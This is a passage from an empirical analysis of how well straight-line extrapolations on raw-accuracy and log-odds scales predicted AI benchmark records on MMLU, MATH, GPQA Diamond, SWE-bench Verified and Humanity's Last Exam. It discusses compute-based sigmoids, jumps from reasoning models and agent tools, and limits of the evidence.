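The next table gives the error in months for the eight starts where the score was below 90% and has since reached that level. A minus sign means the forecast date was too early.

| Start | Actual wait | Raw accuracy | Log-odds | Normalised log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Mar 2022 | 21 months | +1 | +13 | +7 |
| MMLU, Mar 2023 | 9 months | −6 | −3 | −4 |
| MATH, Jun 2022 | 27 months | −13 | −14 | −14 |
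| GPQA Diamond, Mar 2024 | 21 months | −7 | −2 | −8 |
| GPQA Diamond, Sep 2024 | 15 months | −12 | −9 | −11 |
| GPQA Diamond, Dec 2024 | 12 months | −11 | −11 | −11 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Dec 2024 | 18 months | −16 | −15 | −15 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Nov 2025 | 7 months | −4 | −2 | +3 |

The average error is about 9 months on all three scales, so none is more accurate overall. Raw accuracy's best result also depends on counting Gemini Ultra's MMLU score of 90.0%, which used voting to combine 32 answers per question. If that score is excluded, MMLU reached 90% in September 2024, and the errors from March 2022 become −8, +4 and −2 months.

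Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have not reached 90% in this series. Extrapolated from June 2025, the log-odds line reaches 90% in autumn 2026 and the raw-accuracy line in August 2027. The best score in September 2026 was 61.4%, so the log-odds date was clearly too early.

### MMLU against training compute

The models that set MMLU's early records have published sizes and amounts of training data, so a forecaster in March 2022 could also have fitted a sigmoid in scaled compute, the kind of curve Epoch AI uses. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, scaled compute is about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 (which scored 43.9%), 1.3 × 10²³ for Gopher (60.0%) and 4.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla (67.5%).

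Gopher scored 16 points more than GPT-3 with almost the same scaled compute, so one sigmoid cannot fit all three well. The choice of the earlier model therefore matters a great deal:

| Curve through Chinchilla and | Forecast if compute grows 4.5-fold in a year | Forecast with GPT-4's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 87% | 98% |
| Gopher | 75% | 85% |

GPT-4 scored 86.4%. With Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the curve through Gopher predicts that score to within 2 points. Gopher and Chinchilla came from the same developer, so differences in data and testing probably distorted this curve less than the one through GPT-3. But nobody outside OpenAI could have known in March 2022 that the record-holder's compute would grow about 43-fold in a year. If we assume a normal growth rate, the same curve misses by 11 points. The curve through GPT-3 then comes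 within a point, but only because it is too steep and the assumed growth in compute is too low, and these errors offset each other.

### Wrong scale or changed rate

If log-odds were the right scale and progress were steady, each benchmark's log-odds would rise at the same monthly rate before and after a start. The table compares the two rates, using the normalised score with a ceiling of 100%.

| Start | Monthly gain before | Monthly gain over the next year | Ratio |
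|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Mar 2024 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Jun 2025 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| MMLU, Mar 2022 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| MATH, Jun 2022 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, Sep 2024 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Dec 2024 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| MMLU, Mar 2023 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| MATH, Sep 2024 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, Dec 2024 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
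| SWE-bench Verified, Nov 2025 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

The rate of improvement fell by more than half after six of the ten starting points. Some slowdown is expected when a starting point follows a jump, because the history before it is unusually steep. At 12 months, the median gap between the raw-accuracy and log-odds forecasts is about 4 percentage points, smaller than the median error of either forecast (about 7 points for raw accuracy and 8 for log-odds). Humanity's Last Exam is the one clear exception, with a gap of 26 points.

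Reasoning models raised scores unevenly across benchmarks. In OpenAI's September 2024 comparison of GPT-4o with the o1 models, the best single-answer score rose from 60.3% to 94.8% on MATH, from 50.6% to 77.3% on GPQA Diamond and from 88.0% to 92.3% on MMLU. In normalised log-odds, these are gains of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The gain on GPQA Diamond equals about seven months of progress at the rate before March 2024. A forecaster could not have predicted this jump on any vertical scale, and one who had seen only the MATH result would have expected far too large a gain on MMLU.

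No trend over time could have predicted MATH's earlier jump, because only one score preceded it. Hendrycks and colleagues instead extrapolated across model sizes and concluded that 40% accuracy would take about 10³⁵ parameters. A line in raw accuracy through their smallest and largest GPT-2 models, which scored 5.4% and 6.9%, reproduces that figure. A line in log-odds through the same two scores gives about 10¹⁹ parameters, which is sixteen orders of magnitude lower but still far too high. Fifteen months later, a version of Minerva with 62.5 billion parameters scored 43.4% after further training on mathematical text, using a vote over 256 answers.

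Human forecasters missed that jump too, expecting 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, when Minerva reached 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). But a month later, Steinhardt forecast the next year's score much better than either line did. The actual score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of that forecast, while the lines gave 85% and 89%. Steinhardt had considered which improvements were still available instead of assuming that a gain like Minerva's would repeat.

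The reverse happened on MMLU. In July 2022, the median forecast on Hypermind for June 2023 was 72.5%. Extending the lines from March 2022 to June 2023 gives 83% on the raw accuracy scale and 80% on the log-odds scale, both closer to GPT-4's 86.4%.

### Changes in tools and agent software

Software around the model can also cause a jump. SWE-bench Verified's record rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 55.0% in early December, a gain of 0.90 in log-odds. On Princeton's leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 29.8% and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.0%, a log-odds difference of 0.37. If the 55.0% agent used a model about as strong as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, better models account for only about two fifths of the gain, and better agent software probably accounts for most of the rest. The announcement of o3 later in December added another 0.73. The December 2024 forecast extrapolated both gains,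 so it was about 19 points too high a year later on either scale.

Nearly all of Vals AI's scores come from one simple agent, so they can be used to remove the effect of agent software from the later part of the record. With that agent, the best score rose from 76.4% in November 2025 to 82.6% in April 2026 and 95.0% in June, which is 0.08 log-odds units a month until April and 0.69 a month afterwards. The second jump therefore came mostly from the models, although memorised answers may have contributed.

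Scores rose most on the longer tasks. Of the 42 tasks that take a person one to four hours, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 40% and Claude Fable 5 solved 93%. On tasks that take under 15 minutes, the score rose only from 88% to 96%.

The jump in scores on Humanity's Last Exam came from tool use. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's deep research agent, which can search the web, scored 26.6% in February 2025, when the best models without tools scored roughly 9%. A line from the benchmark's first score to the agent's score a month later would have reached 90% before June 2025 on either scale. The record without tools was still below 22% at that time.

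The rule against tools also affects the MATH result. According to a comment on Steinhardt's 2023 review, GPT-4 with a code interpreter scored 84.3% in August 2023. The forecasts from June 2022 for that month are 91% on the raw-accuracy scale and 92% on the log-odds scale. They are too high by 6 to 8 points if tools are allowed, and by more than 21 if they aren't.

### How far the results generalise

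The eleven starts are much less evidence than eleven independent tests would be, because the same few models set records on several benchmarks. The arrival of o1 alone affects the results for MMLU, MATH and GPQA Diamond. The choice of benchmarks also favours steep trends over the no-change forecast, because these five were included for being famous, and a test on which models barely improved would be unlikely to make the list.

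A forecast from a line through two points can change a lot with the choice of starting point. The second GPQA Diamond forecast started in September 2024, and its 6-month errors were +12 percentage points for raw accuracy, +3 for log-odds and +5 for normalised log-odds. With a June 2024 start, they would have been −11, −13 and −9. All three forecasts would have been too low instead of too high, and raw accuracy would have had a smaller error than plain log-odds.

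The scores also come from different test set-ups. OpenAI announced o3 with 87.7% on GPQA Diamond but later reported 83.4% for the released model at high effort. On MATH, it reported 60.3% for GPT-4o and 72.2% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Deliberate exaggeration is probably not the main problem, since Epoch AI found that most developers' reported GPQA scores were close to its own results.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified are harder to compare. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that other leaderboards often mix scores for the full exam with scores for its text-only questions. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, found that most of the 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard came from industry, where companies submit whole agents and not just models. Repeating this test with a different list of records could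 easily change individual errors by several points, enough to reverse the order of the scales where they nearly tie.
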